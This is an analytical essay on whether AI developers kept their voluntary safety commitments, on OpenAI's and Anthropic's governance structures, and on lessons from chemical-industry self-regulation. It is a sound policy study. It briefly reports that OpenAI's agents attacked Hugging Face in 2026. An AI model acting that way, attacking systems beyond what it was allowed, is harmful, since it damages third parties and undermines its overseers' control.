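In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, to protect the models' weights from theft, to reward outsiders who found weaknesses, and to publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do.

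Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the record of all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

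On average the companies scored 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, did worst with 13.3%. The weakest commitment was protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies earned nothing. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but the companies' individual scores work out at 17%.)

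| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report what their models shouldn't be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk listed | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
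| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also serves as advertising. This fits the idea that companies keep profitable promises, but the rest of the table fits it only loosely. Helping citizens understand AI is fairly cheap, yet no company earned the point for it. Guarding model weights is expensive, but developers have their own reasons to do it. The low scores for guarding weights are probably due in large part to secrecy, since publishing details of a company's defences could help a thief.

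The study's main limitation is that it could score only what companies chose to disclose. A company with excellent security would get a zero if it published nothing about it. The commitments mostly didn't require companies to publish evidence, so a zero usually means that a promise was unverifiable rather than broken.

A point doesn't prove much either. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse there. The scores also can't show whether the companies would have done the same without the promises.

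### Later scorecards and the Seoul commitments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes a broader scorecard, the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or worse. No company scored above a D on its plans for keeping AI from destroying or permanently disempowering humanity.

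These grades measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. A developer that promised very little and kept its promises would still get a poor grade. The index is more useful for checking whether the promises were substantial.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, this time including xAI, made more specific commitments. They agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk they would find intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four other companies joined later.

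Compliance with the promise to publish a framework, which anyone can check, was mixed. About a dozen of the twenty companies had published one by the end of 2025. xAI produced a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. OpenAI (2025) said in a progress report before the summit that it remained committed to its promises, and described its framework as "a living document". It replaced the framework two months later.

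The promise to halt development is much more expensive to keep, and a company doesn't have to act on it until a model becomes dangerous enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common element of published frameworks. Developers wrote most of these conditions when their models were still far from meeting them.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

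When OpenAI set up Leike's team on controlling superintelligence in July 2023, it promised the researchers "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be spent over four years. (Compute is computing power.)

Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to the promised 20% of computing power. The company had also never settled how to count the 20%, which might have meant an equal share each year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year.

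Altman replied that Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do. A few months later he restated the promise, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The amount promised would now grow with OpenAI's computing resources instead of being tied to what it had in 2023, but "safety efforts" could include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which any company selling a chatbot has to do anyway. The original promise was for research on a problem that customers didn't yet have.

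It's fair to call OpenAI's original promise broken. OpenAI could argue that it had until 2027 to deliver, but that argument became much weaker when the company dissolved the team after ten months. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any accounts that would let outsiders check whether it is keeping the new promise.

The original promise also became easier to keep each year, because a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 was a shrinking share of its total. If its computing power tripled annually, that share would be about 2% after two years. In the first year, though, chips were scarce, and any chip the researchers used couldn't serve ChatGPT's customers or train the next model. OpenAI seems to have fallen short in that first year, when keeping the promise was most expensive.

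### Google's late safety report

In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which immediately topped a popular public ranking of chatbots. It published no safety report with the model. A short model card followed on 16 April, but outside experts complained that it left out important details of the safety tests.

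Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card once the model was generally available. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling them.

The White House commitment set no deadline, so Google may not have technically broken it. But the public was already using the model, even though Google called the release experimental. Such a report is meant to let outsiders judge the risk while it still matters, and they went three weeks without one.

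If Google had already run the tests, as it said, writing them up would have added little expense. The episode is therefore poor evidence about what Google does when safety is expensive, but it suggests that reporting wasn't a high priority. OpenAI did something similar that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

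OpenAI replaced its safety framework in April 2025. The new version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated High could make known ways of causing such harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI promises not to release one without adequate safeguards. A model rated Critical could create a new way of causing such harm, so OpenAI promises safeguards during its development too.

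The framework also allows an exception. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It may do this only if

1. it judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk,
2. it publicly acknowledges the change, and
3. it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

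OpenAI argues that a reckless rival raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own precautions can achieve. The argument has some merit, because if one company will tell anyone how to make a nerve agent, a second company's refusal protects very few people.

The exception ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of its least careful rival. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. The exception also requires that the drop add little risk, but OpenAI itself would judge that, and a second dangerous model usually adds to the danger from the first.

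A rival's behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any formal exception. The framework lists the "baseline risk from other deployments" among the things OpenAI's safety staff consider when deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it must announce that it has lowered its standards only when it uses the formal exception.

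In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the planned changes at some length but doesn't mention rivals' safeguards. In November the company described its newer precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but it doesn't seem to have published a new framework by the end of that month, so the exception is probably still in force. OpenAI has not announced any use of the exception.

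That summer OpenAI also faced a more demanding promise in the same document. If a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's reading of the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

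On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might be Critical. Eleven days later it said many jobs involving Astra were still paused, but some training and testing continued under its strictest security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later. In November it gave a few vetted customers a second Critical model, built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

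It's hard to say whether OpenAI kept this promise. The pauses were real, and the company said its new security work had caused "great cost and delays". It can argue that Astra had no confirmed rating until September, and that by then the new rules amounted to a Critical standard. But OpenAI settled on those rules when it already had the model and wanted to release it. Updating the framework in advance, as it had expected to do, would have avoided that.

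### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures. The pledge helped build Anthropic's reputation as the careful developer.

The policy did affect what Anthropic released. In May 2025 the company launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and against misuse for making weapons, because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them. Shortly before the launch, however, it had narrowed the security standard to exclude some threats from its own employees.

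In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that it couldn't meet some of the strictest requirements alone, since protecting model weights against the most capable governments would probably require a government's help.

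A 2024 version of Anthropic's policy already said that the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 exception closely resembles this one, so developers can copy each other's loopholes as well as their precautions.

The new condition limits how long any pause could last. If the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, a company that stops only while it is well ahead will be free to start again within months. Anthropic's handling of Mythos fits this policy closely, because the company had a lead of several months and used some of it to keep the model from the public. In November 2026, nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it was postponing a training run. The policy doesn't seem to require that delay, since Anthropic had close rivals by then.

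Anthropic openly revised this promise rather than breaking it. But people had relied on the old version, and someone who joined the company in 2024 because of it, or defended it to a skeptical politician, had no say in the change.

### Whether a rewritten promise is worth anything

Policies like these should change when the evidence changes. The first ones, written in 2023, relied on guesses about what future models would be able to do and how to test for it. A company that strictly followed a mistaken rule could waste months guarding against something harmless and miss a serious danger. Kaplan's argument about competitors is also strong. In the earlier game between two companies, a company that was cautious alone did worst, and if Anthropic stopped for a year, the developers who overtook it might well be less careful.

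Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, but it made its promise to pause anyway and got credit for it. Such a promise is useful mainly when the company would rather not pause, and competition is the most predictable reason it wouldn't want to. If competition is enough to cancel the promise, it's hard to see when the promise would ever have applied.

A promise that a company can rewrite still constrains it a little, because rewriting can be embarrassing, though critics conclude that such a promise binds nobody. If dropping a pledge would cost a company $500 million in lost goodwill, the company would keep it through a delay costing $300 million but not through one costing $3 billion. Such a public promise therefore discourages small breaches but does little to prevent large ones. The penalty may also be lower than one would hope. Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast after it dropped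 its best-known safety promise, and although customers had plenty of other reasons to buy, there is little sign that many left over it.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a standard definition of accountability with three requirements. Others must be able to see what a company does, a competent body must be able to make it justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Developers' promises meet the first requirement in part. Reporters and former employees can ask for a justification, but a company doesn't have to answer them. (California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, although they can still amend it.)

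A company that revises its safety rules because it has learned something, rather than because the rules have become inconvenient, will sometimes tighten them. OpenAI did so in August 2026, when it extended its monitoring to far more of its training. Such a company will also tend to make changes before it knows which model they will affect. OpenAI and Anthropic could make their promises more credible by agreeing that any loosening takes effect only after, say, six months. They could still correct their mistakes, but they couldn't relax a rule to release a model that was ready to sell.

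Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 is hard to sum up as either principled or opportunistic. It dropped its pledge to pause, but it also lost government business by refusing to allow certain military uses of its models. That refusal was expensive, but it still left Anthropic free to develop new models, which the pledge would have required it to stop doing.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia took part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to four layers of protection:

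1. internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, including for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and to make sure that they don't hack into other systems
2. an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls
4. an independent committee of the board to receive everyone's reports

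The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord at length. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, but the companies commit to them "regardless of whether this is required". Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people more confidence in the technology.

The accord creates no legal duties and no penalty for ignoring it. Kumari's *US AI accord* explains that it also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what counts as independent. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge them, or exclude the biggest risks from the audit, and still claim to comply. Desai's firm sells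 such audits and would gain from stricter rules about who can do them, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies making them, and verifiable by the public. The accord is better suited to its companies than the 2023 commitments were, because it is aimed at those that train frontier models. It is less precise, since it covers the whole subject in about a page and sets no date for any of the four layers. It is also no easier for the public to verify, because the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and none of the four layers requires the company to publish their findings.

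This makes compliance hard to recognize. OpenAI's 2025 framework already called for a group of senior staff to oversee its safety decisions and a board committee to oversee that group, so the company had much of the second and fourth layers on paper before it signed. More than two weeks before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had also pledged to accept embedded evaluators. If they now report having all four layers, that will show little about what the accord changed.

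By the end of November no signatory had prominently reported completing an audit under the accord, though two months is a short time to hire an auditor and finish an audit. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), which puts the deadline around the start of February 2027. It would be better evidence that the accord matters if a signatory that had no outside auditor in September hired one and published the results, including the unflattering ones.

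## Whether charters and boards withstand investors

Executives can rewrite a safety framework almost whenever they like. Changing who elects a company's directors, or whose interests those directors must serve, is harder because it usually requires a shareholder vote and sometimes a government's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on that difficulty to keep profit from deciding everything. OpenAI's structure has been through a severe conflict with investors and staff, while Anthropic's has not yet faced one.

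### A nonprofit in charge and a cap on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it needed money for computing power, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and give staff a financial stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. As TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains, the directors had to serve OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

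OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

Such a cap affects an investor's behaviour only when their returns are close to it. If that $10 million stake had grown to $300 million, its owner would still gain from any further rise and so would want growth as much as any ordinary shareholder. The cap determined who would get the money if OpenAI became extremely profitable, but it did little to reduce the pressure to become that profitable.

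### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The structure had formally worked, since a board that investors had not chosen and could not outvote had removed a powerful chief executive, but Altman was back within five days.

Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after Altman's dismissal, according to Fortune (2026). The company was worth more than $80 billion, and some employees had been expecting to sell part of their stake soon. The dismissal put that sale in doubt.

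Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable by offering to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its existing models. If the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no employees, while its former staff continued the work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say.

The directors made things worse by not explaining their decision. They gave the public no example of what Altman had concealed. Toner offered some the following May, including that he hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, but by then it was too late to help. Employees deciding that weekend whether to sign the staff's letter had to weigh a popular boss and a valuable stake in the company against one vague sentence from the board. The directors may have had legal reasons to say little, but they needed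 the staff's support and didn't explain why they deserved it.

Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman then left the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, so this wasn't a clear conflict between safety and profit. But the same pressures would have applied if it had been, and a board's power to dismiss a chief executive is much weaker when employees can leave with him.

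### The restructuring

By 2024 OpenAI's investors wanted it to have a more conventional corporate structure. That October they invested $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. In December OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control.

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers objected to OpenAI's proposal in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both attorneys general oversee charities and can go to court if a charity misuses its assets. The letter argued that the nonprofit held its control over OpenAI for the public's benefit, and that money for charitable work couldn't replace that control. The proposal would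 also take away the public's main way of enforcing the mission.

OpenAI gave way in May, after discussions with both attorneys general, and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors got the rest. The cap on returns disappeared. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and the attorneys general attached further conditions:

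1. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
2. A safety committee of the Foundation can require precautions, including stopping a release.
3. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
4. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

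The first condition is stricter than anything in ordinary company law. However, someone has to decide whether a choice is about safety, and executives could describe a launch date as a commercial matter. The third condition is weak because it lets almost all the same people sit on both boards. Directors who approve a risky launch at the company are unlikely to overrule themselves at the Foundation.

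The investors won unlimited returns but did not get rid of the nonprofit. OpenAI's charter did little to protect it, since OpenAI's own leaders had proposed giving up the nonprofit's control. That control survived because two public officials used their legal power to defend it.

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars, also tried to stop the change. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. He ran a competitor, xAI, so he also had commercial reasons to sue. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the verdict did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken their promises.

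### What the law asks of Anthropic

Anthropic has never had a nonprofit parent. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic lists all three on the cover of its prospectus.

Delaware law allows Anthropic's directors to put safety ahead of profit but rarely requires it. The law does not set how much weight each should get, and a court will accept the directors' decision if they informed themselves, had no personal conflict of interest, and didn't choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. The directors could probably defend either delaying a model of doubtful safety for six months or selling it at once.

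Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less than 2%. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) implies that investors valued Anthropic at roughly $970 billion in May 2026, when 2% would have cost about $19 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. At that price, anyone with about 20,600 shares could sue.

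A group worried about safety could therefore gain the right to sue Anthropic by buying about $2 million of its stock. A hedge fund that wanted faster releases could do the same. People who own no shares can't use this rule, although someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary liability claim.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic added another safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. The trust has five seats for trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026).

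The trust does not run the company. Its power comes from one of the five classes of shares that Anthropic described in its prospectus and that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains for small investors:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the votes in total |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
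| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The Business Times reports that the trust elects four of the board's seven directors. But according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust alone elects three, and shareholders elect another three in votes that the founders control. The trust also nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Head Topics expects the founders to control.

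Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" elects and removes the board majority, which leaves room for an exception like this. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) also reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. If Head Topics is right, the trust can't assemble a majority against the founders' wishes and can only prevent them from assembling one without a director it nominated.

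The trust has not always used its power. In early October 2026, before the share sale, it was entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was empty, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Dario Amodei able to break a tie. The vacancy may have been innocent, since few people are qualified and willing to serve, but while it lasted the trust's appointees were not a majority of the board.

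The founders' 50.1% of the vote doesn't shrink if Anthropic issues more shares. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, though some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders can't agree, their vote generally follows the Class A shareholders' vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. So Amodei can't control the company alone, but he needs the support of only three co-founders.

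This arrangement could last for decades. Unless the founders end it themselves, it generally lapses only 450 days after the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. The trust keeps its share after that.

### Can the founders overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust could restrain the founders only if the employees didn't side with them, and OpenAI's employees sided with Altman almost unanimously.

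Mowshowitz's claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Anthropic created Class E shares so that employees could vote on certain limited matters, and changing the trust would be an obvious one. But the cover of the prospectus doesn't list those matters, and Mowshowitz's summary doesn't specify what majority the founders and employees would need.

Anthropic has said since 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Loops looked for this power in the company's charter as it stood before the share sale and didn't find it. The charter allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. Loops inferred that the power to override the trust must be in the trust's own agreement, which isn't public.

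The information is firmer about what happens after the founders' special share is gone. The Business Times reports that taking back the trust's seats would then require 85% of all Class A shares, including those not voted. If the owners of 80% of the shares all voted to remove the trust's power, they would still fail. Outside investors are therefore unlikely to abolish the trust by themselves, and the more realistic threat to its independence comes from inside the company.

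Some way of overruling the trust is defensible. Its five trustees choose their own successors, and if they became foolish or fell under somebody's influence, the company would need a way to remove them. But outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic's threshold for overruling the trust is sensible until they know what it is.

### A costly delay that shareholders oppose

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model and its safety staff want three more months of testing. By the earlier rough estimate, the delay would cost $2.3 billion to $3.4 billion in revenue, and the large shareholders strongly oppose it. The table shows what each group could do, depending on whether the founders favoured the delay or wanted to release the model anyway.

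| Group | If the founders want to delay | If the founders want to release |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders | Complain, sell or sue, but not outvote the founders | Sue, if they think the release is reckless |
| The trust | Support the delay, or appoint directors who oppose it | Replace the directors it controls, but not order a delay |
| The board | Approve the delay or overrule management | Stop the release or dismiss Amodei, if four directors agree |
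| Employees | Resign, or use their limited votes if these apply | The same |
| Business partners | Use their contracts, but hardly any votes | The same |
| People the model could harm | Nothing under the company's charter | Nothing under the company's charter |

If Anthropic's founders want to delay a product launch, the shareholders can do very little. Managers and the board normally decide on launches without a shareholder vote. If shareholders tried to elect new directors, the founders would outvote them with 50.1% of the votes. Shareholders also couldn't replace the trust's directors. A lawsuit would probably fail too, because the delay serves Anthropic's stated purpose and the prospectus warned investors about such decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes a warning that Anthropic might delay or abandon opportunities even if that hurt shareholders in the near term.

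Investors could still push the share price down. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but each has up to about $20 billion in Anthropic shares at the listing price, based on the holdings Financial Express published. A founder with $20 billion in shares would keep about $4 billion, and would lose about $800 million of that if the shares fell by a fifth. Thousands of employees would lose money too. A lower price would also make it more expensive to raise capital, and Anthropic has promised to spend several times the cash it has.

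The trust would face a harder test if the founders wanted to release the model. It can remove the directors it elects, but it can't fire Amodei. Suppose it replaced those directors with people who opposed the release. If the trust controlled four of the seven seats, its directors could stop the launch or dismiss him. If it fully controlled only three and the seventh director sided with the founders, the trust's three directors would lose the vote four to three.

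Even a trust that won the vote might face a staff revolt like the one OpenAI's directors faced. TIME reported that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried customers and investors in 2023 that a crisis like OpenAI's couldn't happen at Anthropic. He was right that the trust can't dismiss a chief executive over a weekend. But Anthropic's staff also own valuable shares, and plenty of companies would hire them. A board that wanted to stop a launch would have to persuade them that the danger was real. That may be easier at Anthropic than at most companies, since many people joined it because they worry about AI.

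### Founder control at Meta and Google

Founders who hold most of the votes can protect a company from investors even if it has no trust or public purpose. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14% of Meta but casts about 61% of the votes, The Business Times reports, and all ten shareholder proposals failed in May 2026. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares in its parent company that carry ten votes each, which together give them just over half the votes.

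The founders of Meta and Google had enough votes to ignore investors who wanted quick profits. Zuckerberg could delay every Meta model for a year, and shareholders could not remove him for it. Page and Brin's votes would also have protected Google if they had decided to be patient, but in December 2022 they came back to help it catch up with ChatGPT.

Founder control also protects a company from investors who want it to be more careful. Shareholder activists at Meta, who did not have control, spent years trying to raise the issue of children's safety at its annual meetings. Meta resisted them, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

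DeepMind tried instead to negotiate limits on its owner's control. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never named publicly. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. They told staff in 2021 that the talks had ended without an agreement, according to a Wall Street Journal report in May of that year. In 2023, as it hurried to compete with OpenAI, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group.

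DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google already owned it and it depended on Google to cover its losses, which were £477 million in 2019. Anthropic's founders had much more bargaining power when they wrote their protections into the charter, because investors still wanted to invest.

### Room to refuse

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, argued in *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023 that even creative corporate structures struggle to restrain the profit motive. The recent crisis at OpenAI was a good example. Investors had no votes there, but the company still needed their money, and its employees had become investors too.

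The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust are more hopeful. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents it as a way to adjust corporate governance for a technology that may soon become immensely powerful. The lawyers were describing their own work for a client, but their argument doesn't require the trust to remove the profit motive. A structure can be useful if it lets executives refuse something profitable without losing their jobs.

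The Business Times cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as an example of what founder control allows. Anthropic refused in February 2026, before the founders had their special share, so the new share structure can't explain the refusal. Still, investors who bought shares that November had no vote on whether to continue the dispute, and at a company with ordinary shares they might have forced a settlement.

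Other critics think these arrangements give insiders too much freedom. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, called Anthropic's arrangement "deviously self-serving" and wanted investors to pay much less for shares that gave them so little say. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, objected to a similar arrangement at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where the parent company, Unilever, couldn't easily remove independent board members whose decisions hurt it. He told Fortune that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much damage they did.

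Fried and Tallarita can both be right, though they seem to disagree about whether such boards are too strong or too weak. OpenAI's directors could fire Altman without explaining their decision to anyone, so they had few allies when the staff revolted. A board that had to justify its decisions publicly might have acted more slowly and lasted longer.

The strongest case for Anthropic's design is that it lets the founders be cautious if they want to. Investors can't easily force them to release a model, and the trust gives someone else a limited power to object if the founders become reckless. But the public didn't choose the founders or the trustees and can't dismiss them. The attorneys general could impose conditions on OpenAI because it began as a charity, but they don't have the same power over Anthropic, which never was one.

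## What outside checks can and cannot do

An outside check can make an accident cost an AI developer more, make it more likely that someone notices when the developer cuts corners, or give someone else the decision about a model. If a check only changes the costs, the developer still decides whether the expected loss from an accident exceeds the gain from an early release, so the public still depends on its judgment. If a government can block the release, the public depends on the government's judgment as well.

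Chemical and nuclear companies tried policing themselves decades ago, with very different results.

### Chemical companies without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's American trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Members agreed to more than 100 management practices, such as continually reducing waste, but each company set its own targets. Each company also graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check the grade, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) quotes one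 of the association's board members, who called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used official emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and checked whether firms improved relative to that prediction.

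Members were dirtier than comparable firms, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. A stricter test, which in effect compared firms before and after they joined or left, found no significant difference. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't helped its members improve.

Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half in those years, so someone who saw only the members' figures might have credited Responsible Care. King and Lenox thought membership could act as a "smoke screen", because a dirty firm that joined looked much like a clean one. Their study explained little of the variation in how fast firms improved, though, and members may have reported their pollution more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

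The trade association responded in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that self-regulation programmes work better when campaign groups or the threat of regulation can discipline members, and when third parties check them. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors but, like the early Responsible Care programme, has no penalties.

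### Nuclear companies that pay for one another's accidents

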